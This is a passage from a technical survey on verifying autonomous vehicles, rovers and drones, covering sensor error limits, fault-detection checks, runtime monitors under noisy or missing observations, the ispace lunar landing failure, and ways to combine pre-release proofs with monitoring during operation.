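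Akinwande and colleagues say that their proofs hold for the stand-in, and that no formal guarantee connects it with the camera it replaces. Its images resemble the simulator's more closely than those of earlier stand-ins, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. But if the stand-in never generates a patch of glare that hides the obstacle, the proofs do not cover that glare.

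The error limits of Geng and colleagues avoid this gap because they come from running the actual perception software on images. If engineers collected those images with a real camera on real roads, the limits would apply to that camera in those conditions. However, Geng, Peper, Scarbro, Miao and their colleagues all used simulated images in their experiments, so their numbers apply to simulated cameras. The proofs by Akinwande and colleagues are further removed from real cameras because their stand-ins imitate a simulator that itself imitates a camera.

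### What if the error changes?

Each of these methods replaces the assumption that the sensors are right with the assumption that their errors stay as measured. This is an improvement because hardly any sensor is exactly right, whereas an error limit can be true and engineers can test it. But a fault or a new environment can make this assumption false too. If the distance sensor develops an offset of 5 metres on top of its usual 4-metre error, a reading of 34 metres may mean a gap of only 25. The proof then no longer applies to the car, even though its arithmetic is still correct.

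Test data are unlikely to include rare faults such as the one behind the Qantas dive, which would almost certainly not appear in a thousand test runs. Designers can allow for some faults explicitly. If a car has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading, that reading is within 4 metres of the truth even when one sensor gives a wildly wrong reading, as long as the other two are within 4 metres. The proof then depends on two sensors never failing together.

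*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a study of robots that interact with people, notes that its conformal guarantees are statistical, not worst-case, and may fail when the robot's own actions change the situations it meets. To address this, it proposes adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the limit as conditions change.

*SAFEVPR* (2026) explains why such remedies don't always work. It studies robots that locate themselves by matching camera images to stored ones, which may have been taken in very different conditions. One standard repair gives more weight to old test data that resemble the new conditions. When the change is severe, a few examples receive almost all the weight and the system declines to answer nearly every time. Adaptive methods need to learn during operation which answers were wrong, but a lost robot cannot tell. The study therefore claims no formal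 guarantee under arbitrary change and measures how well its method performs in practice.

Miao and colleagues reply that any method that learns from data will face the same difficulty. Peper and colleagues address it most directly, by measuring whether the old error rates still apply and lowering the confidence in the proof if they don't. But someone has to collect readings with known true states in the new environment before the system relies on the proof there. A company could do this before sending its cars to another city, but not for a fog bank that a car meets on the way. In the fog, the car would have to check while driving whether its error limits still hold.

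## Runtime monitors and the errors in what they observe

A monitor receives a stream of events from the running system. In the cruise control, each event could list what the agent believes and what it has just done. After every event, the monitor reports whether a specified property is satisfied, violated or still undecided.

### From events to verdicts

Suppose the property is that the agent accelerates only while it believes "safe". A monitor would give these verdicts on a short run:

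| Event | Agent believes "safe" | Agent accelerates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |
| 2 | Yes | No | Not yet known |
| 3 | No | Yes | Violated |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Violated |

This monitor needs only two internal states. It starts in "not yet known", moves to "violated" at the first offending event, and stays there. Bollig proves that final verdicts are always permanent, because a monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated" only when every possible continuation of the run would give the same result.

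The agent obeys the rule in the first two events but might break it later. A monitor can therefore detect a violation of an "always" property, but it can never confirm that the property holds on a run with no fixed end. For an "eventually" property, such as reaching a destination, it can confirm success but never failure on such a run. If no finite run can settle a property, as with the one verified for the cruise control, engineers can make violations detectable by adding a deadline, such as requiring the agent to brake within half a second of losing the belief "safe".

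Another option is to accept a probable answer. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes monitors that always answer true or false, together with a confidence level. The system must be a finite Markov chain, meaning it moves among a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Each possible move must also have at least some minimum probability.

A monitor checks only the run it observes, so it can reveal a programming error only when the error occurs. Suppose the agent wrongly accelerates if the driver releases the brake at the exact moment "safe" disappears. This might not happen until after years of driving, and the monitor would report it only after the agent had given the command to accelerate.

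### Checks on sensors

A monitor that reads only the agent's beliefs cannot determine whether they are true, as the frozen distance sensor showed. To detect a sensor fault, the monitor has to examine the sensor readings.

Even then, a monitor can detect a fault only if the fault changes what the monitor receives. Bollig calls a fault diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, an observer can eventually be certain that it has. There may be no limit on how long this takes. If a car follows another at a steady 60 metres and its distance sensor freezes at 60, the readings stay correct until the gap changes, which could be a second or an hour later.

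A missing reading is the easiest fault to detect, because a timer can raise an alarm when a reading is overdue. Engineers commonly use four kinds of check on readings that do arrive.

A **range check** rejects impossible values, such as a distance of −5 metres. It would have caught Schiaparelli's negative altitude, but it misses any plausible wrong value, including Lion Air's 21° offset and a distance reading frozen at 60 metres.

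**Rate of change.** If the gap between two cars never changes faster than 70 metres per second, readings taken a tenth of a second apart should differ by at most 7 metres. Checking this limit, with some allowance for noise, catches a spike from 40 metres to 200. The check misses slow drift, since an error that grows by one metre a month adds only about 0.00000004 metres per reading. It also misses a constant offset, unless the offset appears suddenly while the monitor is running. A correct reading can fail the check if another car cuts in and the distance to the nearest car suddenly drops.

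A limit on how fast readings may change won't catch a frozen sensor, but engineers can also set an alarm for readings that don't change at all. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the sensor rounds to the nearest 0.1 metre. At a constant gap, two successive readings match only about 1.4% of the time, and ten in a row almost never do. However, a sensor that reports its maximum range when the road is clear would set off this alarm on every empty road.

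Comparing sensors can reveal an offset or a frozen value that looks plausible on its own. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the software can use the middle value.

The limit on disagreement has to allow for noise. If each of two sensors has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 metres. A limit of 14 metres would produce a false alarm in slightly less than one comparison per million. But a 5-metre offset in one sensor would trigger the alarm in only about one comparison in 1,400. At ten comparisons a second, the monitor would take more than two minutes on average to detect the offset.

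Comparing sensors does not help if they are all wrong in the same way. Fog could hide a lorry from two identical cameras, and both would report a clear road. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two safeguards.

**Comparison with a motion model.** The software predicts each reading from its previous estimate and the vehicle's measured movement. If the gap is 60 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the reading one second later should be about 50 metres. A sensor frozen at 60 metres would fail the check, although 60 metres is a plausible distance.

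Comparing each reading with a prediction misses an offset that was present from the start, because the readings still change by the right amount. It misses a constant delay for the same reason, as long as the closing speed is steady. Slow drift can also go undetected, since the software normally uses each new reading to update its estimate, so the estimate drifts along with the sensor. When a reading and a prediction disagree, the error may be in the prediction.

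### ispace's first Moon landing

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because software rejected correct altitude readings. The company published its analysis a month later (ispace, 2023).

The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April. On the way to its landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply because the ground below was suddenly lower. The reading now differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had expected, so a filter treated it as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude readings from then on.

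The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned. Its software estimated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell freely. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 kilometres takes about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres per second.

ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor gave false altitudes. That danger is real. The company's second lander also crashed, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that ispace's investigators identified a problem with an altitude sensor. On the first mission, however, the filter turned a correct measurement into a false belief about altitude.

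Simulations might have revealed the problem, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, a space newsletter, that ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said at a briefing that the company had chosen the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch and had done its extensive testing for an earlier site on a plain.

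ispace's filter never accepted the altitude sensor's readings again, whereas the software on Qantas Flight 72 made nearly the opposite mistake by accepting a new value unchecked after only 1.2 seconds. A spike usually ends quickly, while a change in ground level lasts, so steady readings after the cliff would have been some evidence that the sensor was working. But a sensor that suddenly develops a constant offset also gives steady readings at a new level. To tell an offset from a real change in ground level, the software would have needed other information, such as a terrain map or a second way to measure altitude.

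### False and missed alarms

A check that runs many times a second needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and gives one false alarm per million checks. In 10,000 hours of driving, it makes

10 × 3,600 × 10,000 = 360 million checks

and raises about 360 false alarms. If a real fault occurs once in the same 10,000 hours and the monitor detects it, only one alarm in 361 is real, or about 0.3%. The earlier image classifier had the same problem when most of its images showed an empty road.

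The car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours. If it made an emergency stop on the motorway each time, the stops could be more dangerous than the fault the monitor is meant to detect.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per 360 million checks. In the example with two distance sensors, engineers could do this by raising the limit on disagreement from 14 metres to about 16.8. But the monitor would then take nearly two hours on average to detect a 5-metre offset, instead of about two minutes.

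Averaging is more effective against this fault. If the monitor averages ten successive differences once a second, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 metres. A limit of 5.3 metres would then give even fewer false alarms than the limit of 16.8 metres, and the monitor would usually detect a 5-metre offset within a few seconds. But this requires the noise to be independent from one reading to the next. Averaging can also hide a brief error, because a single 40-metre spike would add only 4 metres to the average.

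### Monitoring with a limit on sensor error

Monitors for other properties also depend on imperfect data. Ferguson and Logan (2026) mention in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Lost data from unmanned aircraft can cause spurious readings, and engineers have had to tune monitors by hand to cope with them.

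If engineers know a limit on the sensor error, a monitor can consider every state that fits the readings and raise an alarm if any of them breaks the rule. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a simulated robot arm with five joints. The monitor checked ten times a second whether the arm might have entered a forbidden region. It can't miss a violation as long as the errors stay within their limits, and it missed none in about 700,000 events.

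The monitor can raise false alarms. It represents the possible states as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape whose description grows with each new measurement. To limit that growth, the software repeatedly replaces the shape with a simpler one that encloses it, as in reachability analysis. The extra space can overlap the forbidden region even when the original shape does not.

With the best single method of simplifying the shape, the monitor gave false alarms in 29.68% of the events where it should have given none. When the software chose a method at each step, the rate fell to between 1.76% and 5.08%, depending on how it chose. At ten checks a second, even 1.76% would mean more than 600 false alarms an hour, although many would probably occur close together while the arm was near the boundary.

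These figures also leave out some false alarms. Krsmanović and colleagues counted an alarm as false only if a monitor that never simplified the shape would not have raised it. But that monitor also has to allow for sensor error, so it can raise an alarm when the real arm is outside the forbidden region.

### Events that a monitor cannot tell apart

A limit on numerical error doesn't help when a monitor receives named events and some of them are missing or ambiguous. Conventional monitors treat a missing statement as false, just as the cruise-control agent does. Ferrando and Malvone's *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* shows how this leads to wrong verdicts, using the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera and a radiation sensor.

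In this example, the monitor cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or alpha, beta and gamma radiation from one another. Here is the run they use:

| Step | What happened | What a conventional monitor received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Rover inspects barrel 1; cut; gamma radiation | Rover inspects barrel 1 |
| 2 | Rover inspects barrel 2; cut; gamma radiation; rover decides to return to base | Rover inspects barrel 2; rover decides to return to base |
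| 3 | Cut | Nothing |
| 4 | Rover signals a warning | Rover signals a warning |

One property is that the rover at some point inspects a barrel with no cut and then moves on to the next barrel. The conventional monitor received no report of a cut at step 1, so its verdict was "satisfied". Another property is that the rover never returns to base unless there is gamma radiation. The monitor received no report of radiation at step 2, so its verdict was "violated". Both verdicts were wrong, and later events could not change them because they were final. With full information, the verdict on both properties would have been "not yet known".

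Ferrando and Malvone replace each statement with two, one meaning that it is true and the other that it is false. If the monitor receives neither, the statement is unknown. When the monitor can't distinguish several statements, it receives "true" for the group only if all of them are true, and "false" only if all are false. At step 1 there is a cut but no stain, so the monitor receives nothing about either.

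This discards some useful information. A camera that can't tell a cut from a stain could still show that the barrel has a mark, but the monitor can't represent "cut or stain".

Unknown statements can leave a property undefined, meaning neither true nor false from the monitor's point of view. Software normally constructs a monitor from two automata, simple machines that read the events so far. One determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the property, and the other whether any could violate it. Ferrando and Malvone add a third, which determines whether any continuation could leave the property undefined. The verdict depends on which outcomes are still possible:

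| Outcomes still possible | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated |
| Undefined | Undefined |
| Satisfied or undefined | Not yet known, but never violated |
| Violated or undefined | Not yet known, but never satisfied |
| All three | Not yet known |

For the property about moving on from an undamaged barrel, the new monitor reports "not yet known, but never violated". The rover may already have done this at step 1, so the monitor can never establish that it didn't. For the property about returning to base, it reports "not yet known, but never satisfied", because the return at step 2 may have broken the rule and the monitor can never rule that out. Given the first verdict, the rover's agent could take another picture of the barrel instead of treating it as undamaged.

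Ferrando and Malvone proved that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same. The proof assumes that engineers have correctly listed which statements the monitor can't distinguish. If they believe a camera can tell cuts from stains, but it reports a cut as a stain, the monitor can give a wrong verdict.

### Selecting what to observe

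A monitor that avoids wrong answers in this way also gives fewer definite ones. Sometimes it could get the missing information by using more resources, such as battery power to run another sensor. Ferrando and Malvone therefore specify the resources needed to tell apart the statements in each indistinguishable group, and limit the total the monitor can use. The software scores each group by how much the property depends on its statements, then selects the groups with the highest total score within that limit.

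In the rover example, separating cuts from stains uses 2 units of the budget of 3, and separating the types of radiation uses all 3. One property holds if there is a cut at some step and the rover signals a warning at the next step. For this property, the cut-and-stain group scores 0.7 and the radiation group scores zero, so the software separates cuts from stains. The monitor can then report "satisfied", because it receives the cut at step 3 and the warning at step 4.

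To check some properties, the monitor needs both kinds of information. One example is the claim that either no inspected barrel ever has a cut or there is never gamma radiation during an inspection. To show that this is false, the monitor must detect both a cut and gamma radiation, but separating both groups at once would cost 5, which exceeds the budget. Ferrando and Malvone also tested a version that can choose again every two steps what to separate. It first separated the radiation types and detected gamma radiation at barrel 1. It then separated cuts from stains and detected a cut in barrel 2, which showed that the claim was false without exceeding the budget. If only barrel 1 had been cut, the monitor would have missed the cut because it was separating the radiation types at the time.

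They also tested four scoring rules on 10,000 random properties and 100 random runs, which gave a million verdicts for each rule. A baseline rule that gave no statement priority over the others left the property undefined in 2.97% of cases, and the best rule reduced this to 1.69%. The share of definite verdicts, either "satisfied" or "violated", barely changed, from 45.1% to 45.3%. Ferrando and Malvone acknowledge that the scoring rule made little difference overall, but suggest that it would matter more if it suited the application.

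Their work focuses on monitors that analyse recorded runs after the system has finished. The prototype reads a run one event at a time, and checking time grew in proportion to the length of the run, so the prototype could also work during operation. The experiments don't show how well a rover could switch its sensors on and off in time to get the information it needs.

### Estimating risk from noisy observations

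Ferrando and Malvone's monitor treats a statement as either known or unknown. If engineers know how often each observation is wrong, a monitor can instead calculate the probability of danger. A common tool for this is a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves among states with given probabilities. An observer sees only signals whose probabilities depend on the current state.

Suppose the gap to the car in front is either long or short. At each step, a long gap has a 5% chance of becoming short, and a short gap has a 10% chance of becoming long. The sensor reports a long gap as short 5% of the time and a short gap as long 10% of the time. The monitor starts with a 1% probability that the gap is short.

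1. Before the next reading, the probability of a short gap is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 5.85%.
2. The sensor reports "short". The probability of a short gap and this report together is 0.0585 × 0.9, or about 5.3%. The probability of a long gap and the same report is 0.9415 × 0.05, or about 4.7%. The gap is therefore short with a probability of about 53%.
3. If the next report is also "short", the same calculation gives about 95%.

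A monitor that raises an alarm at 80% would wait for the second report. It would estimate the risk of a collision within the next few seconds by multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of a collision from that state and adding the results.

### Using ranges of probabilities

These calculations can underestimate the risk if the probabilities in the model are wrong. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) replaces each fixed probability with a range. The monitor then reports the highest risk of any model within those ranges.

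In their small example, a system moves from its starting state to a safe state with a probability of 70–90%, or to an unsafe one with a probability of 10–30%. Both new states look the same to the monitor. After the move, the monitor reports a risk of 30%, although the true risk could be as low as 10%.

The software learns the ranges from simulated runs. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data accumulate. The software regularly compares the highest and lowest risk for sample runs. Where these are far apart, it collects more simulations of similar situations. It stops when the average difference falls below a chosen limit.

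Skurka and colleagues proved that their monitors never report a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the exact probabilities, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. Even the ideal monitor makes mistakes, because its observations are noisy.

One test used a 1,170-state model of an aircraft landing while vehicles crossed the runway, and the monitors had to predict collisions up to 25 steps ahead. Two of the monitors learned to predict risk from the data, without a model of the system. One used regression, which fits a formula to the data, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction. The table gives rates averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. The rates of missed danger are high because the average includes thresholds at which a monitor almost never raises an alarm, so they are best compared with the ideal monitor's.

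| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Probability ranges | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The monitor with probability ranges was slightly more cautious than the ideal one. Conformal prediction missed far fewer dangers but gave about three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues say its accuracy was poor because it was designed for systems whose movements involve no randomness.

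In another test, one robot observed the position of a second and the monitor estimated the risk of a collision. An ordinary hidden Markov model, which uses single probabilities, matched the ideal monitor almost exactly on average, missing 76.1% of dangers with 17.1% false alarms. The version with probability ranges missed 70.6% and had 21.4% false alarms. But the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, usually by a little, while the version with ranges hardly ever did. The difference was larger in a test with very rare situations. The ordinary model had few examples of them and sometimes gave a low estimate when the true risk was high, whereas the ranges stayed wide and produced a high estimate.

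The method was less reliable when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learning software. In a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor then underestimated the risk in some runs. On a large airport model, with 10,760 states, none of the methods came close to the ideal monitor, and a test with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. On a model with 2,161 states, the monitor took 20 milliseconds to estimate the risk, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary hidden Markov model. The monitor is still fast enough for ten checks a second, at least on the server the researchers used.

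The ranges come from simulated runs, so they cover a sensor fault only if the simulations included it. If the landing aircraft's camera missed vehicles more often than in the simulator, the true probabilities could fall outside the learned ranges, and the monitor could report a low risk while a vehicle was on the runway.

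## Ways to combine static and dynamic checks

Developers often treat proofs made before release and monitoring during operation as separate work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the result as a fragmented safety argument that is hard to maintain as the system changes. To connect the two, developers have to pass information from one to the other, such as a model of the environment, a condition derived from the proof, or a limit that the proof assumed. That information largely determines which errors the combination can detect.

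Static proofs can be combined with runtime checks because the proofs have the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe", which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assumption/guarantee style. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests monitoring such assumptions during operation, including those about sensor error, because the proof no longer applies to the system once they fail.

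### One environment model for both checks

Restricting an agent's inputs makes model checking faster, but the proof doesn't cover any inputs the developers ruled out. For example, if a cruise control system crashed whenever someone pressed both pedals, a checker that never tried that combination would miss the fault.

In their 2018 experiments, Ferrando and colleagues wrote a single description of the events that could occur and used it for both model checking and runtime monitoring. An event was either a change in the beliefs supplied to the agent or an action by the agent. Their software turned the description into a program that fed permitted inputs to the model checker. While the agent drove a simulated car, a monitor compared events with the same description and reported an error if it did not permit an event.

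They first tried the description with no restrictions. The checker explored 4,906 states, the same number as with an environment model written by hand, which had taken 32 minutes and 17 seconds. This suggests the generated model was right, although they had not yet proved that generated models always match their descriptions.

They then added two assumptions:

- The driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time.
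- The driver accelerates only when it is safe to do so.

Together these rule out six of the sixteen possible inputs. The checker proved the same property in 8 minutes and 22 seconds, using 1,677 states.

To show the risk, Ferrando and colleagues altered the agent so that it no longer overrode a driver who pressed the accelerator, even when the agent lacked the belief "safe". With free inputs, the verified property no longer held, because a driver who kept accelerating in an unsafe situation could prevent the car from ever braking. With restricted inputs, the altered agent still passed because the model included no driver who behaved this way.

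In a motorway simulation, they could make the altered car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor detected the broken assumption as follows:

1. The abstraction step withdraws "safe". From then on, the description does not permit "driver accelerates" until "safe" returns.
2. The driver presses the accelerator, and "driver accelerates" arrives.
3. The monitor finds no permitted step for this event and reports an error.

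The error means the car is now in a situation the proof did not cover. The monitor only recorded the error and did not take control. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that if this happens during testing, developers should correct the description and repeat the model checking. If it happens in service, the system could hand control to a person or a failsafe. They also note that some violations, such as pressing both pedals, might be harmless, and that their monitor does not distinguish these from dangerous ones.

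The second assumption is also easier to break than it sounds. If the driver is already accelerating when the car in front slows down and "safe" disappears, the monitor would report an error, because the description does not permit that event either. Yet this may be ordinary traffic, so an assumption that shortens model checking can produce a monitor that drivers trigger every day.

### The Mars rover

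The original notation was hard to read, so in 2021 Ferrando and colleagues introduced a simpler language for these descriptions. Developers can state that one belief occurs only when another is present, that one event must come before another, or that an action causes a belief.

They repeated the cruise-control experiment, keeping the assumption about accelerating only when it is safe and pairing it with a new one, that the driver must have accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit. This reduced the search from 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds with free inputs to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

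The new assumption is doubtful because the agent's goal is to reach the speed limit, which it can do without the driver touching the accelerator. The monitor would then report a violation even though the cruise control had worked as intended.

Model checking a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover produced a result only when the inputs were restricted. The rover patrolled four points, raising and lowering a camera mast and moving an arm on the way. Its environment could supply any combination of eight beliefs, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs at each step. When all of them were allowed, the model checker ran out of memory.

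Ferrando and colleagues added nine constraints. The wheels, mast and arm each had to be ready before the rover could believe it had completed a movement. Neither the mast nor the arm could be both open and closed. Each of the four commands to open or close the mast or arm had to produce the matching belief. The checker then needed only 51 seconds and 10,438 states to prove that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first point with its mast open and arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and arm open.

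This proof assumes that the mast never jams. A test of the monitor simulated a mast that failed to open, so the belief "mast open" never arrived. The monitor checks the order of events and has no timer, so it reported the violation only when the rover gave its next command, which was to turn its wheels. If the rover had done nothing more, the monitor would not have reported a violation.

The monitor averaged about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, so speed was not an obstacle. Detecting a jammed mast shows that the proof no longer applies, but the proof does not cover what the rover should do next. The developers could instead have included mast failures in the model, as Dennis and colleagues did with the satellite's thrusters, but the search would have taken longer and the property would probably have been weaker.

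### Testing the monitor with a frozen sensor

Ferrando and colleagues tested what happens when an assumption about the driver or one about the mast is broken, but neither test involved a sensor that reports something false. The earlier example of a stopped lorry shows what their 2018 monitor would do with such a sensor. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs a gap of 100 metres. The table compares a working distance sensor with one that has frozen, so that "safe" is always present. In both cases, the driver has not noticed the lorry and presses the accelerator when it is 80 metres away.

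| What happens | With a working sensor | With "safe" frozen at true |
|---|---|---|
| The gap falls below 100 metres | The monitor receives the removal of "safe" | The monitor receives nothing |
| The agent responds | It brakes | It maintains its speed |
| The driver accelerates at 80 metres | The monitor reports a violation | The monitor accepts the event |

With the frozen sensor, neither assumption about the driver appears to be broken, because the driver has not pressed both pedals and "safe" was present when the driver accelerated. The monitor reports no violation until the car hits the lorry, however hard the driver accelerates.

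The fault has therefore disabled half of the monitor, because the second assumption compares the driver's behaviour with the belief "safe", and that comparison can never fail if the belief never disappears. A dead brake-pedal sensor would disable the other half, because the monitor would never receive "driver brakes" and could not detect both pedals being down.

If "safe" is instead permanently missing, the monitor reports a violation as soon as the driver accelerates. This alarm is useful, but it attributes a sensor fault to the driver.

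The monitor compares reported beliefs with a model and cannot check the facts independently, so it can detect a false belief only if that belief conflicts with another event. The rover's monitor could detect the jammed mast because the belief "mast open" was missing. If a faulty switch had reported the mast as open, every event would have matched the model. Ferrando and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty in forming beliefs to future work.

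### Monitors derived from a proof

A monitor that reads measurements instead of beliefs can compare them with the laws of motion. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive such monitors from the same model that they use to prove the system safe. Their logic has two operators for statements about a model α, which describes both the controller and the physical motion:

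- [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α.
- ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run of α.

The safety proof, done in advance, uses the first operator to show that no run of the model leads to a collision. The monitor uses the second to check whether some run of the model could have produced the latest measurements. Suppose x grows at the rate x² + x and is currently 2. The model could produce a next measurement of 3 but not 1.9, because x never decreases from 2.

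Real measurements contain errors, so Mitsch and Platzer assume that each reading ŷ is within a known limit Δ of the true value y. The monitor then checks whether

∃y ( |y − ŷ| ≤ Δ and ⟨α⟩ the next reading is as observed )

Some true value y close to the first reading must be able to lead to the second. A proof tool eliminates y in advance and leaves a formula that contains only readings, commands and arithmetic, so the monitor doesn't have to search for y while the car is moving.

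The monitor only establishes that at least one possible true value fits, so the advance proof has to cover every value within Δ of the reading. The controller must choose a command that is safe for all of them. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the system is still safe if the controller does this, the sensors stay within their limit, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Their main example is an aircraft avoiding another that flies at constant speed. Suppose the speed sensor has an error of at most 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only successive readings has to accept any change up to that large. If the readings drift from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.8, the monitor accepts both changes, although no constant speed could produce all three readings.

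To catch this, Mitsch and Platzer added an estimate that accumulates over time:

1. The reading of 0.5 means that the true speed is between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The reading of 0.65 means that it is between 0.55 and 0.75. Combined with the first reading, this leaves 0.55 to 0.6.
3. The reading of 0.8 would require a speed of at least 0.7. No speed fits all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm.

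The same method could catch some frozen distance sensors. Suppose the car approaches a stopped lorry at 3 metres per reading, and another sensor correctly measures the closing speed. The distance sensor, which can be off by up to 4 metres, freezes at 120 metres. A monitor that compares only successive readings allows a mismatch of up to 8 metres, so it never raises an alarm. The accumulating monitor raises one at the third repeated reading, 0.3 seconds after the freeze, because the car has then moved 9 metres closer with no change in the measured distance, and sensor error can account for only 8.

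If no other sensor measures the closing speed, neither monitor raises an alarm. The sensor would also report a constant gap if the vehicle ahead were moving at the car's own speed, and a model of motorway traffic has to allow for that.

Mitsch and Platzer explicitly assume that sensors are not faulty, and leave fault detection to software that compares several sensors. Their monitor may catch a frozen sensor, but their theorem does not guarantee that it will. If a fault produces readings that fit the model, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the car is safe.

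They also tested monitors in 50-step simulations, repeated 100 times for most systems. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, 94% of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted were free of deviations from the model, compared with 100% for a train controller. Sensor error hid a deviation in the other 6% of the accepted water-tank steps.

### Watching the limits that a proof assumed

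A simpler approach is to monitor one number assumed in the proof. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) did this in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* for a simulated delivery robot facing an oncoming obstacle. They wanted to show that the robot never collides while moving, which means it must stop in time.

The robot begins to brake when the distance to the obstacle falls to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover in the meantime at its maximum speed, and a buffer. In one example, the robot assumes a maximum of 0.2 and obstacles in the environment model move at no more than 0.15, so the model checker proves the robot safe. When an obstacle moves at 0.25 during operation, the monitor detects that the assumption is false, and the robot brakes to a stop.

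Whether the robot stops in time depends on when the monitor detects the problem. Suppose braking takes two seconds and obstacles are assumed to move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. An obstacle moving at 0.25 metres per second then covers 50 centimetres instead of the expected 40, and the buffer has to cover the extra 10. Aniculaesei and colleagues kept the assumed maximum at 0.2 metres per second and tested various obstacle speeds and reaction distances. The monitor made the robot safe in some situations that the proof did not cover. But collisions still happened when obstacles moved much faster than assumed, or when the reaction distance was too short, even if the obstacle kept to the assumed speed.

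A monitor like this depends on a measurement of the obstacle's speed. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, an obstacle moving at 0.25 appears to move at exactly 0.2, and neither the robot's braking rule nor the monitor responds.

Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues monitored the assumptions behind drone missions in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. Their software generates a flight plan from a logical description of the task, and the plan is guaranteed to succeed if its assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, this guarantee is still true but no longer ensures success, and the user may believe that the drone did its job when it didn't. They call this a silent mission failure.

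In a search-and-rescue mission, for example, the plan treats an area as searched once the drone has photographed it, which assumes that the photograph covers the whole area. The monitor therefore checks that the drone is close to its target and within about 3 degrees of level the whole time the camera is taking the picture. It also records whether the drone has entered a no-fly zone, and how far. The researchers flew a small drone and analysed its data afterwards for such entries.

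In a second mission, a simulated aeroplane patrolled three places while the monitor predicted its path. The plan assumed that the aeroplane could follow its route closely, which is difficult in strong wind. If the monitor predicted a near miss, the aeroplane would try again. If it predicted a complete miss, the aeroplane would go on to the next place, and if the drift was too great, it would abandon the mission. Gorostiaga and colleagues gradually increased the wind. On the second trip to one of the places, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, so the system calculated new routes until it found one that worked. Later the wind became too strong, and the aeroplane received a command to return to its launch point.

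Unlike the robot's monitor, this one acts before the assumption fails, but it also relies on the vehicle's sensors. It filters the drone's position readings, which reduces noise but does not remove a constant offset. If the position were wrong by 20 metres, the drone could photograph the wrong area while every value the monitor checked looked correct, which is the kind of silent failure the monitor was supposed to prevent.

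### Probability calculations made while driving

*Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) combines two model checkers, one used during design and the other while the vehicle drives. The vehicle's task was to find a space in a car park.

The design check looks for inconsistency and instability in the agent's rules. Rules are inconsistent if they can make the same statement both true and false, for example by telling the car both to stop and to proceed. They are unstable if the agent can keep applying them forever without settling on a conclusion. The checker covered 1,052,670 states in 0.038 seconds, far faster than the cruise-control searches. It works on a compact representation of whole sets of states, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' checker runs the agent's actual program.

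While driving, the agent builds a small model of how nearby people and vehicles might move, and updates it every 100 milliseconds. In one example, a pedestrian walking towards the car has a probability of 0.6 of staying on the same path, 0.3 of changing path and 0.1 of stopping. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the highest probability that the car will come within a metre of the pedestrian if the car keeps to its current plan. The result was 0.252 for the pedestrian, calculated in 36 milliseconds, and 0.003 for an oncoming car, calculated in 19 milliseconds. The agent can use these calculations to compare the available actions and choose the one most likely to succeed.

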